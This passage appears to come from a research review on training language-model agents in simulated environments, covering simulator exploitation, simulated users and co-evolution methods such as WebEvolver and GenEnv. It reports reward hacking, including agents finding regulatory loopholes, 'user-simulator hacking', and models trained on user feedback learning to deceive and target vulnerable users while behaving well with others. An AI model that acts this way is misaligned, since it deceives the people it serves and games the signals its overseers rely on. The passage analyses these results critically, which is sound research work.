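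The teacher switched from dancing to singing in response to a false reward within one episode. Its weights did not change between the two actions, so it did not learn the switch through training. Trying something similar was a sensible response to the points it had apparently earned. Fine-tuning could have passed this behaviour on to the student, which copies the teacher's decisions. But the student would copy singing whether or not it had earned points, and Gou and colleagues do not show whether the invented reward affected the student's later behaviour.

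They say explicitly that their examples do not show how common such errors are. Their results show only the overall effect of using the simulator, measured as the share of the teacher's improvement that the student kept:

share kept = (student's score − untrained score) / (score with the record − untrained score)

Without a simulator, students kept an average of 83.8% of the improvement across five games, compared with 57.3% with one simulated response. The researchers tested long simulated rollouts only in *Detective*, where the student kept 19.2%, compared with 68.1% with one simulated response and 86.7% without a simulator.

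This pattern would be expected if simulator errors accumulate, but it varied between games. In *Acorncourt*, the student trained with one simulated response scored 53.6, compared with 34.9 without a simulator and 38.5 for the model with the record. In *Enter*, the same method left the student slightly worse than before training. The experiment doesn't separate invented points from other errors, such as wrong descriptions, so it is unclear how much of the loss the invented points caused.

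### Are the loopholes in the rules or in the simulator?

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, had to rule out simulator exploitation as an explanation for their results. They tested whether a model trained for reward would find loopholes in regulations without being told to look for them. They built 72 simulated institutions, 32 of them based on real rules whose loopholes regulators later closed. One covers airline tickets, where a traveller can save money by booking a connecting flight and getting off at the connection.

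The agent, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes a plan. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, acting as the simulator, then translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences from written instructions and calculates a score. The agent has no access to the list or the instructions. Whenever the agent finds a loophole, the system adds a rule against it, and training continues with a variant of GRPO. In the 32 historical cases, the agent's plans covered 61% of the fixes that regulators had made.

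But a plan could also score well because of its wording. For example, Gemini might turn a vague promise of "strategic coordination" into a profitable action that the plan never described. To test whether the agent had learned what the simulator rewarded, the researchers formed 441 pairs of plans. Both plans in a pair answered the same prompt and came from the same stage of training, but only one had earned a positive score. They asked the policy model twice which plan would score higher, reversing the order of the plans the second time.

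The model chose the better plan in 53.7% of the 882 answers. It was right 66.0% of the time when the better plan came first and 41.5% when it came second. These two figures would add up to 100% if the model only had a preference for the first plan. They add up to 107.5%, so the model had at most a slight ability to tell the plans apart.

The test is good evidence that the model could not reliably predict the simulator's scores when asked. It does not rule out that training favoured wording that Gemini happened to reward, because GRPO makes rewarded text more likely whether or not the model can explain or predict the reward. The result also counts against the researchers' preferred explanation. The score is supposed to follow from the rules, so a model that understood which plan better exploited the rules should also have passed the test. It is also unclear from the description of the test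 whether "the policy LLM" was the model before or after training. If it was the untrained model, the result shows little about what the model learned in training.

The researchers also checked the simulator's first step, in which Gemini translates plans into actions. Two people independently reviewed each of 64 plans, and 89.8% of their judgements accepted Gemini's reading as reasonable. All the disputed readings were among the 46 plans in which Gemini had recorded at least one action. Both reviewers accepted Gemini's reading for 74% of those 46 plans.

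This makes widespread misreading unlikely, but the reviewers could not detect errors in the consequences or the score because they saw neither. The sample covered every historical case and different stages of training, but the researchers did not select plans by score. If training had amplified a rare misreading, it would be most common among the highest-scoring plans, and a broad sample could miss most of those plans.

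The matches with real amendments are stronger evidence, because the amendments did not come from the simulator. Gemini also judged these matches, but human reviewers agreed with it on 93 of 100. A match shows that a plan targets a real gap in the rules, but not that the plan would work in reality as it did in the simulator. It also doesn't show how much training contributed, since an equal number of plans from the untrained model covered 54% of the amendments. The researchers treat their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real-world damage.

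### Simulated tools, search engines and websites

As of October 2026, no published experiment with tools, search engines or websites simulated by a language model appears to show the full pattern of exploitation, in which an agent's simulated reward rises during training while its performance in the real environment falls. The table grades the main cases.

| Case | Learned through training? | Checked outside the simulator? | Grade |
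|---|---|---|---|
| Doom (*World Models*) | Yes | Yes, in the real game | Learned and checked |
| Walking robot (Singh) | Yes, judging by the finished policies | Yes, in a physics model but not on a robot | Learned and checked |
| Points for dancing (Gou and colleagues) | Not shown | No | Single rollout |
| Loopholes in regulations (Liu, Mou and colleagues) | Training raised scores, but perhaps without exploiting the simulator | Partly, by comparison with real amendments | Exploitation neither shown nor excluded |
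| Wrong state changes (Liu and colleagues, *EnvSimBench*) | No agent trained | – | Inferred |

The closest measured case involving a language model is in *LOGIGEN*, where the agent exploited a simulated user; the next section covers simulated users. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the simulator, rather than the agent, learned to win reward by praising its own output, which is a problem for co-evolution.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SearchGym*, report a similar problem in search agents, although the search results came from stored documents rather than a simulator. To save money, researchers often train these agents on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, which may contradict the expected answers or lack them. An agent can then lose reward for reasoning correctly, or gain it for an invented answer that happens to match. Zhang and colleagues blame such errors for unstable training and collapse.

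Another possible case, this one with simulated tools, is the agent whose multi-turn tool use collapsed when Tang and colleagues trained it with Simia-RL. But its score on airline tasks rose, so it may just have become too specialised. The scores are not enough to tell whether it had learned to exploit an error in the simulator.

The lack of cases is partly due to how researchers test their agents. In *PhGPO* (2026), a language model writes the tools' output during both training and evaluation, and the agent never calls a real API. If the agent learned a kind of call that works only in the simulator, the final test could count it as a success. Other studies do test their agents outside the simulator but mostly report final scores, which can hide bad behavior. Li and colleagues list possible "distributional bias" from the simulator as a limitation. The experiment in *From Word to World* replayed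 simulated rollouts in the real environment but did not follow an agent through training.

Many training runs were also short. Simia-RL's lasted little more than 60 steps, and an exploit that is rare at first may take longer to become common.

Many warnings about simulated tools are therefore based on inference. For example, *EnvSimBench* (Liu et al.) states that agents trained in hallucinated environments "optimize against corrupted reward signals".

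*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in the real environment. The simulated shop in the previous section's worked example is exploitable in this sense, because immediate refunds score higher there than the proper procedure. The paper proves that such a reversal is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Even for small sets, the conditions that can rule out reward hacking do not rule out exploitation of a simulator. However, the paper derives a limit on rollout length within which an agent can avoid a weaker form of exploitation.

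The proof shows that a misleading pair of policies exists, but not that training will find it. The Doom simulator could not keep track of the number of monsters, so it probably ranked some pairs of policies wrongly at every temperature. Yet an agent trained in it at a temperature of 1.15 survived longer in the real game than in the simulator.

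## What goes wrong when the simulated party is a person?

A simulated person is harder to check for accuracy than a simulated tool, because nobody can say exactly what a real person would have replied.

### How a simulated user works

A simulated user starts from a prompt that the agent never sees, which contains a persona, a goal and rules for revealing the goal. In an example from *LOGIGEN*, the user is a company director who wants a backup flight and a backup hotel for a board meeting. The prompt tells the model to ask for a business-class flight under $500 and not to mention the hotel until the agent has booked the flight, as if the director had forgotten it. It also lists things the director doesn't know, such as the flight codes.

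At each turn, the model simulating the user reads the conversation so far and writes one message. The general rules in *LOGIGEN* come from τ-Bench, the customer-service benchmark that preceded τ²-Bench. They tell the model to give only the information needed at that point, and to say it doesn't remember if the agent asks for a detail that isn't in the prompt. When the model judges that its goal has been met, it writes a stop signal that ends the episode. The simulated user therefore controls how much the agent finds out and how long the agent has to finish. If the simulated user stops too early, the agent can lose its reward on a task it was about to complete.

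Researchers can check a simulated API by comparing its reply with the one a real API gave, but this doesn't work for a simulated person. A customer asked for her order number might type it, look for it, ask why the shop needs it, or give up, and none of these responses is wrong. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, describe the user as the environment's dynamics, since the user's reply determines what the agent sees next. They argue that a language model playing a role reacts nearly the same way every time, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed.

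Researchers therefore compare how often people and simulators do something across many conversations. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, score each kind of behaviour as

similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H)

where M is the simulator's rate and H is the rate among people. People used polite words in 15.3% of their turns and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives a similarity of 48. Because the formula compares averages, it can miss a lack of variety. If half of all customers were polite in 30% of their turns and the other half never were, a simulator that was polite in 15% of turns in every conversation would score 100.

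### People and simulators on the same tasks

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) described direct comparisons between simulated and human users as scarce. Two studies from early 2026 made such comparisons on τ-Bench, where a program keeps the records and checks the result.

Zhou and colleagues had 451 people in the United States and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups of people covered all the tasks, so the researchers could measure how similar people are to one another. They combined behaviour, the agent's success rate and the user's ratings into an index of similarity to people, from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more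 capable models were not reliably more realistic.

The table gives some of the largest differences in behaviour. UserLM-8B is a model trained to imitate users.

| Behaviour | People | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Turns with polite words such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Turns that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
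| Turns that suggest another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers, email addresses and similar details per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Share of the user's words in the first two turns (50 tasks) | 32% | 43% (GPT-5-mini) |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant typed only a name and postcode, and later wrote "I am not sure" when asked which order to return. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the identification request in full sentences, explained that it couldn't remember the order number, and thanked the agent at the end. It took three turns, compared with the participant's eight.

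Simulators also tend to volunteer details from their instructions too early, although their prompts usually tell them not to. The study measured how many details appeared and when, so it does not show simulators reciting their prompts. Some models also lost track of their role. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

Simulated customers can be too cooperative. In an airline task, the agent pointed out that a booking didn't match the trip the customer had described. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway. When the human participant in the same task was shown the wrong booking, they wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it.

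The evidence that simulators lack frustration is weaker. Zhou and colleagues found less accusatory language in simulators' messages than in people's, but in a test on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used words expressing emotion as often as people did, in 1.3% of turns. GPT-4o could exaggerate frustration, with lines such as "Ugh, can't anything go right?" The researchers counted words without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake, so the counts don't show how simulated or human customers react to errors.

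The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" for agents. This fits the behaviour they observed, but part of the gap may come from the study's design, because participants were acting out written instructions and were more likely than real customers to forget what they wanted.

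In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this problem in failed conversations. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with human participants to the user, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users. Their sample was small, with 45 conversations of each kind.

### Whose behaviour does the simulator copy?

Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each participant completed four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers had chosen the tasks to cover six levels of difficulty, defined by how often the agent succeeded in five attempts when GPT-4o also played the customer. The average success rate with the simulated customer was therefore 50% by design.

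With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, but the rate was much higher for speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The simulated customer therefore gave a good estimate of overall success for Standard American English speakers, but its estimate was more than ten points too high for African American Vernacular English speakers. Differences between the four countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

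The researchers also report that tests with simulated customers underestimate the agent's success on the hardest tasks. The agent never succeeded on these tasks with the simulated customer but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Some of this difference is probably due to chance. An agent that completes a task 30% of the time will fail five times in a row about one time in six, so picking tasks with five failures also picks some that the agent failed only through bad luck. When the researchers asked the simulator to be less polite and ran the tasks again, 11 of the 18 moved to a different difficulty level. They attribute this to the new prompt, but some tasks would probably have moved even with the original one. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between dialect groups, because both groups worked on the same tasks.

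The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who trains an agent with one simulated customer therefore also sets how hard the training is, and perhaps whose way of speaking the agent learns to handle.

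Better instructions may not solve this. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to instruct GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people on the same tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% among people, and turns containing a long dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% among people. The simulator became less realistic overall, with its score on the index falling from 70.9 to 64.6.

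### When the user's approval is the reward

These differences matter more if the simulated user also scores the agent. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on feedback, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better feedback. In the refund example, the agent could get a good rating by telling the customer that her money is on its way when the shop has refused the refund.

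Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This makes the problem hard to find, because a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

This is reward hacking, but it isn't necessarily simulator exploitation. Real people can also be misled into giving good ratings, so the simulated users may have been accurate and the flaw may have been using their approval as the reward. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find vulnerable users if they exist, but not how many real users would respond the same way. Williams and Carroll also tested further safety training and judges that filter out bad replies during training as remedies. These helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation.

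Zhou and colleagues later found that satisfaction and success can differ widely with real people too. When the database check marked a task as failed, the person playing the customer judged it a success 70.6% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the check, which accepts only one final state and can miss valid solutions. Another possible reason is that customers tend to believe an agent that says it has done what they asked. Using a language model to give the ratings adds further error. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, although it was slightly stricter in judging task success.

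### Training with more realistic users

Suh and colleagues tested whether a more realistic simulated user produces a better assistant. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing only the simulated user. One was a larger Qwen model prompted to role-play a person, and the other was the same larger model fine-tuned on the human messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two judges that knew the user's goal scored each conversation.

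Afterwards, 283 people worked on a writing task with two of the assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. The table shows the judges' scores out of 100 with each simulated user, and how often people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | Preferred by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
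| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but people had no measurable preference for it over the untrained model. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user did equally well with the role-playing user, despite never training with that user, and people preferred it to the untrained model. Both training runs used the same judges, so the judges can't be the reason only one assistant improved for people. Part of the 20-point gain may still have come from the assistant learning what the judges scored highly.

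Training with the role-playing user worked better when the researchers took its first message from a real conversation, and better again when they gave it varied personas. On WildBench, a test made from real users' requests, the assistant's win rate over the untrained model rose from 55.4% to 59.9% and then 61.3%. The win rate was higher with the fine-tuned user, at 68.4%, and reached 75.0% with a larger version of it. Using a larger model for role-play made no significant difference.

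Fine-tuning on real conversations has limits, however. UserLM-8B, introduced in *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), was also trained on WildChat, yet it scored only 62.0 on the realism index in the customer-service study, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o. *Flipping the Dialogue* found that assistants performed worse with UserLM-8B and attributed this to its greater realism. Zhou and colleagues also saw lower success rates with it than with people, but they attribute this to its difficulty in following complex instructions. A low success rate alone cannot show whether an agent failed because the simulated customer behaved like a real one or because it strayed from its assigned goal.

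The benefits Suh and colleagues found may not extend to customer service either. Their participants did only writing tasks, and on WildBench the fine-tuned user had no significant advantage over the role-playing one in mathematics or coding, where the right answer depends less on the conversation. They also warn that a simulated user has to stay realistic as the assistant changes. The people in WildChat were responding to particular OpenAI models, so their messages may poorly predict how people would respond to an assistant that behaves differently.

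### A predictable customer

*LOGIGEN*, a paper from Baidu and Tsinghua University, measured what an agent can learn from a simulated user when everything else is reliable. The agent's tools ran on a real database that rejected forbidden changes, and the reward compared the database's state with a target state. The agent got partial credit for moving the database closer to the target and full success only if the final state matched. A false confirmation or a flattering message therefore earned nothing by itself.

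In one experiment, researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on a subset of their tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. Only the customer's temperature differed between the runs. At 0.1 its replies were highly predictable, and at 1.0 they were more varied. The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and reached them sooner.

The researchers then tested both agents on τ²-Bench at different stages of training, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer. The agent that had practised with the predictable customer kept its high scores with DeepSeek-V3.2. With GPT-4.1, its score on retail tasks rose until about step 600 or 700 and then dropped sharply, while its training reward stayed high. The agent that had practised with the varied customer received less reward during training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 stayed stable or kept improving,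 and it eventually overtook the other agent.

The test tasks, databases and success criteria were the same with both customers, so the difference must come from the customer. Changing the customer can affect the results even when the database is reliable, because the agent depends on the customer for information and consent. Suppose a shop's agent learns that a particular question makes the simulated customer name the order, choose the refund method and confirm, all in one message. The agent then makes a correct refund, and the reward based on the database is also correct. If another customer answers the same question with "What do you mean?", the agent may be unable to continue.

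Predictability makes such a habit easier to learn, because a question that nearly always gets the same helpful answer earns reward more consistently.

### Exploitation or adaptation?

*LOGIGEN* calls this "user-simulator hacking" and suggests that the agent found phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies. The agent may instead have just adapted to one simulated user's style, so that it might struggle with a different user. For example, it could have learned to ask very short questions because DeepSeek-V3.2 always understood them, without getting any information that a real customer would have withheld.

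The published results fit both explanations. Higher rewards don't distinguish between them, since a predictable customer is easier to serve. The drop with GPT-4.1 shows that the agent lost some general ability, but ordinary specialisation could also cause this. The researchers don't report how often the simulated customer gave away information too early, or whether this became more common during training. Counting such hints at different stages of training would help to separate the explanations.

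It is also unclear whether the agent became worse at serving people, because GPT-4.1 was itself a simulated customer and no people took part in the experiment. *LOGIGEN* doesn't mention repeated runs, so the timing and size of the drop might vary. But under either explanation, the agent's weakness grew as its reward rose, and a test with the training customer alone would have missed it.

That is a reason for caution about *LOGIGEN*'s main result. Its best agent succeeded on 79.5% of τ²-Bench tasks, up from 40.7% for the original model, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. The researchers used the more varied setting for this agent, which should reduce the problem. Several of the systems in their comparison had GPT-4.1 as the customer, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

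Raising the temperature is a simple way to vary the customer, but it only makes one model's replies more random. The researchers suggest using several models, a range of personas, and users who interrupt or make mistakes. Suh and colleagues' results support using personas, though in their experiments a model fine-tuned on real people's messages was a better partner.

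## Does training the simulator along with the agent help?

As an agent improves, it reaches situations that were missing from the simulator's training data, so a simulator that was accurate at the start can mislead the agent later. To keep the simulator up to date, developers can use *co-evolution*, in which they periodically run the agent in the real environment, record what happens, and retrain the simulator on those outcomes before the agent practises in it again.

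Robotics researchers use this method because training on real robots needs constant human supervision. In *WoVR* (2026), a robot's policy improves inside a simulator, then produces a limited number of new rollouts outside the simulator, which the researchers use to refine it. *Rollback* (2026) explains that a simulator needs more than its initial training data, demonstrations by human operators, because these seldom show a robot failing in a new way. If the simulator predicts that a block stays upright when it should topple, a search for good actions can find this error and count the result as a success. *Rollback* therefore adds the policy's recent real rollouts, both successes and failures, to the simulator's training data.

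The timing of simulator updates matters. In the earlier worked example, the simulator usually confirms an immediate refund on an order in transit, which the real shop always rejects. At the start, 100 real rollouts would contain about one such rejection. After ten agent updates, they would contain about 17, giving developers much more data for correcting the simulator. By update 30, nearly every rollout would reveal the error, but the agent would have almost stopped using the proper procedure. Even in a corrected simulator, only about one in nine groups of 16 attempts would then include a success, and the other groups would provide no training signal for GRPO.

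### How WebEvolver works

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WebEvolver*, applied co-evolution to agents that use real websites. The researchers, at Tencent AI Lab, started both the agent and the simulator from the same open model, Llama-3.3-70B. Their method has six steps:

1. Llama attempts 1,516 tasks on live websites. It reads each page as an accessibility tree and can click, type, scroll, go back or stop.
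2. The untrained Llama also acts as the judge. It reads each rollout and decides whether the agent completed the task, and the researchers discard the failures.
3. They fine-tune Llama on the reasoning and actions in the remaining rollouts. The resulting agent attempts the tasks again, and its successes join the training data for a round-two agent.
4. They use the same rollouts to fine-tune a separate copy of Llama as the simulator. It learns to predict the next page from the current page, the agent's action and a record of earlier actions. They do this after each round.
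5. The round-one agent, which scored slightly higher than the round-two agent, practises in the round-two simulator. It attempts only tasks that the agents had failed on the real websites, in rollouts of up to seven steps. The untrained Llama again judges which rollouts to keep.
6. The researchers fine-tune Llama on the real successes from round one together with the simulated successes. The result is the final agent, also called WebEvolver.

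The loop is short because simulated rollouts train an agent only once, at the end, after real rollouts have updated the simulator twice. The final agent does not collect more data from the websites for another simulator.

Retraining made the simulator more accurate. GPT-4o rated the predicted pages against the real ones on a scale of 100. The overall score rose from 38.8 for the untrained Llama to 43.2 after round one and 51.8 after round two.

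### Did the simulated rollouts help?

The researchers tested the agents on live websites, using tasks from two benchmarks. GPT-4o read each full rollout and judged whether the agent had succeeded.

| Agent | WebVoyager (473 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (53 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-3.3-70B | 32.98% | 18.86% |
| Self-training, round one | 38.68% | 15.09% |
| Self-training, round two | 38.23% | 16.98% |
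| Self-training, round three | 38.65% | 16.98% |
| Extra synthetic rollouts without a simulator | 38.98% | 18.86% |
| WebEvolver | 42.49% | 22.64% |

On WebVoyager, the agent improved after one round of training on its own successes, then stopped improving. Fang and colleagues attribute such plateaus partly to agents becoming too specialised in familiar routes to discover new ones. Generating extra rollouts without a simulator hardly helped, so the improvement to 42.49% with a simulator was probably not due to more data alone.

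WebEvolver's lead over that control is 3.5 percentage points, or about 17 tasks. With 473 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the lead is encouraging but not conclusive. On Mind2Web-Live, the lead is two tasks. The results also varied a lot between websites. On the Cambridge Dictionary site, WebEvolver succeeded on 53% of tasks and the control on 35%. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, WebEvolver succeeded on 23% and the control on 35%.

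The experiment does not show that updating the simulator helped the agent. Showing that would require comparing the agent with one trained on rollouts from the untrained Llama simulator or the round-one simulator. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li and colleagues, describes WebEvolver as overcoming the plateau that agents reach with a frozen simulator, but the agents that plateaued had not trained in a simulator at all. The survey also says that evidence for co-evolution is rare outside web agents.

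### Do invented pages do any harm?

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator invents content, especially for sites that change constantly, such as BBC News. They argue that these hallucinations "pose minimal risk" and may even add variety to the training data, because the agent can learn to choose actions without perfect pages.

The paper supports this with an example in which the agent opens the "sort by" menu in GitHub's search. The simulator's training rollouts did not include this click, yet it listed the right options, such as best match and most stars. The example shows that Llama had already learned a good deal about common websites. It is not evidence about false pages, because this page was correct.

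Their other evidence is that the final agent scored higher on real websites. This suggests that the simulated rollouts helped more than they hurt overall, but the harmful ones could still have held the agent back. A direct test would replay the simulated successes on the real websites, then compare an agent trained on all of them with one trained only on those that worked.

The training method also limits how far an exploit spreads. In the refund example, if the developers keep only the successes and fine-tune the agent to imitate them, the exploit's share rises from 1% to about 1.5%. Ten rounds would raise it to 37%. Fang and colleagues used simulated rollouts in a single round, so an exploit had little opportunity to spread. Their claim may well be right for one round, but it is little evidence about online reinforcement learning, where the agent might go through hundreds of updates in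 the same simulator.

The choice of tasks creates a further risk. The simulator learned from successful rollouts, as Li and colleagues note, and then had to simulate tasks that the agents had failed on the real websites. Its training data therefore contained little of what goes wrong in such tasks. When the agent succeeds in the simulator, a judge that reads only the simulated rollout cannot tell whether the agent found a better route or the simulator left out the obstacle that stopped it on the real site.

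### Training for the right difficulty

WebEvolver trains its simulator to reproduce recorded pages. Other methods described as co-evolution have different goals, and some do not train a model to simulate the environment's responses.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, train a language model to write tasks that the agent can solve about half the time. Each task comes with a goal, any tools the agent needs, and a reference answer or another way to check the result. If the agent succeeds in a share p̂ of a batch of related tasks, the task writer's reward is

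R = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²)

where β determines how quickly the reward falls as p̂ moves away from one half. Batches with a success rate below 40% or above 60% do not count towards the task writer's training. The reasoning is the same as for DreamGym's task generator.

GenEnv's agent, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, improved from 33.0% to 53.6% on average across five benchmarks. Its score on ALFWorld's household tasks rose from 14.2% to 54.5%, but the researchers split these tasks into single steps, so the score does not measure how often the agent completed a whole task. In a separate comparison on tool use, GenEnv outperformed a version with an untrained task writer by 12.3%. That comparison is better evidence for co-evolution than WebEvolver's, because both versions generated new tasks throughout and only one trained the task writer.

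However, the task writer's reward measures only difficulty. Suppose the task writer produces an ambiguous question with two reasonable answers and lists one as correct. If the agent picks each answer half the time, the task writer gets the maximum reward for a question that teaches the agent nothing. GenEnv checks that rollouts are well formed and that it can score them, but these checks would not catch a wrong reference answer.

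### Training the agent, the reward model and the tasks

*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) jointly updates the agent, a reward model that scores individual steps, and the set of tasks. Its agents work in desktop software and in ALFWorld's own program, so a language model does not generate the environment's responses. The paper also applies the method to coding.

The reward for step i combines the final outcome O, which is +1 for success and −1 for failure, with m separate evaluations of the step, each of which is also +1 or −1:

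Rᵢ = O + (1/m) Σ Sᵢⱼ

The reward model then receives Rᵢ × Sᵢⱼ for each evaluation Sᵢⱼ. For example, if a rollout fails and the three evaluations of one step are +1, +1 and −1, the step's reward is −1 + 1/3, or about −0.67. The reward model receives −0.67 for each positive evaluation and +0.67 for the negative one. Because the average evaluation lies between −1 and +1, it can cancel out the final outcome's contribution to the step's reward but can't reverse its sign. This stops the agent and the reward model from jointly treating a failed rollout as a good one, as long as the outcome is judged correctly.

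A third model rewrites tasks that the agent completes more than 80% or less than 20% of the time, using the reward model's comments on the agent's mistakes. The researchers accept a harder version only if it lowers the agent's success rate but keeps it above 20%, and an easier version only if it raises the rate but keeps it below 80%. As a further check, a stronger model attempted each accepted task 16 times and solved 94% to 97% of them at least once.

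The table shows success rates on kinds of tasks that the researchers left out of training.

| Updated during training | Computer tasks | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.1% | 44.9% |
| Agent | 19.8% | 59.3% |
| Agent and reward model | 20.0% | 61.8% |
| Agent, reward model and tasks | 21.3% | 63.6% |

Each addition helped, but most of the improvement came from training the agent alone. On the 139 computer tasks, rewriting the training tasks raised the success rate by 1.3 percentage points, or about two more tasks completed.

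### Training for agreement with real outcomes

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) presents a method called RWML that directly rewards accurate predictions. A single model is both the agent and the simulator. It first acts in the environment, then practises predicting what each of its actions led to. An *embedding model*, which converts text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares the predicted observation ŝ with the real one s. The distance between them is

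d = 1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s))

where E is the embedding and cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The prediction earns 1 if d is below a set threshold and 0 otherwise. A prediction can therefore earn the reward without matching the real wording. The researchers also drop most of the examples that are easy to predict, so the model spends more of its practice on difficult ones.

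The agent learns to predict real outcomes instead of practising inside the simulator, and this helps it choose actions. Without any reward for completing tasks, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 13.0% to 32.6% on ALFWorld, and Qwen3-8B improved from 31.9% to 38.8% on τ²-Bench. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the tasks then raised the scores to 87.9% and 43.7%, compared with 81.0% and 38.0% for agents that skipped the prediction stage. The same language model played the customer in training and in these τ²-Bench tests, so part of the τ²-Bench gain may depend on having that model as the customer.

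The type of training mattered too. When the researchers fine-tuned the ALFWorld model to reproduce the same real observations word for word, its success rate dropped to 2.8%. Reinforcement learning on the tasks then brought it back up to 80.4%, which was no better than the result without the prediction stage.

The paper reports that the embedding reward was harder to hack than a language model acting as judge. The embedding reward doesn't rely on instructions that flattering text could undermine. It could still miss an important difference, such as the one between "refund approved" and "refund not approved", because the two phrases share most of their words.

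### Looking for the simulator's worst errors

Dann and colleagues train a simulator to be accurate even for the policy that would be most misled by it. Their objective is

min over M̂ of max over π of |V(π, M) − V(π, M̂)|

where M is the real environment, M̂ is the simulator, and V(π, ·) is the average total reward that policy π earns in each. The maximum finds the policy with the largest gap between real and simulated reward, and the minimum adjusts the simulator to shrink that gap.

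Searching through all policies for the largest gap would take too much computation, so the researchers train a policy to look for prediction errors. Another network, the *critic*, learns to tell real outcomes from simulated ones and estimates where the simulator is wrong. The policy earns reward for reaching those situations in the real environment, and the researchers retrain the simulator on the new recordings.

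In one example, an agent has to cross a room through a narrow gap where a strong wind pushes it off course. Random exploration produced little data from the gap, so the early simulator got the wind wrong. The critic flagged the gap as a problem, the next rounds of data collection concentrated there, and the final simulator predicted the wind correctly.

In tests on five simulated mechanical systems, the method reduced prediction error in the most sensitive situations, such as contact with the ground, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with standard training. For a pendulum, it cut the error in sensitive situations from 0.178 to 0.081 but raised the average error from 0.055 to 0.076, so a test that measured only average accuracy would have wrongly favored the simulator with standard training.

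The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the finished simulators. Policies from their method came close to the best possible real reward on all four control tasks, while policies from a standard simulator failed on three. The standard simulator had also learned from a million real steps, collected by an agent pursuing the task's ordinary reward, so fresh real data was not enough by itself. The two simulators differed both in how they learned from the data and in how the agents collected it, so the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed.

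A reward-seeking agent mostly gathers data about actions it already prefers. In the refund example, an error-seeking agent would also request refunds on cancelled, in-transit and already refunded orders, because a simulator might get any of these wrong. This would be risky in a live shop, so developers would need a test copy of the system. Dann and colleagues tested their method on physical control tasks, not on language models, and their "real" environment was itself a physics program.

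### What happens without fresh real data?

Retraining a simulator only on rollouts it helped produce can reinforce its errors. Suppose the simulator confirms 90% of forbidden refunds and correctly rejects the other 10%, and the developers retrain both models on only the successful rollouts. The correct rejections count as failures and are filtered out, so every forbidden refund left in the data ends with a confirmation. The agent learns to request such refunds more often, and the simulator learns to confirm them every time. Because the two models agree more often, the error is harder to notice.

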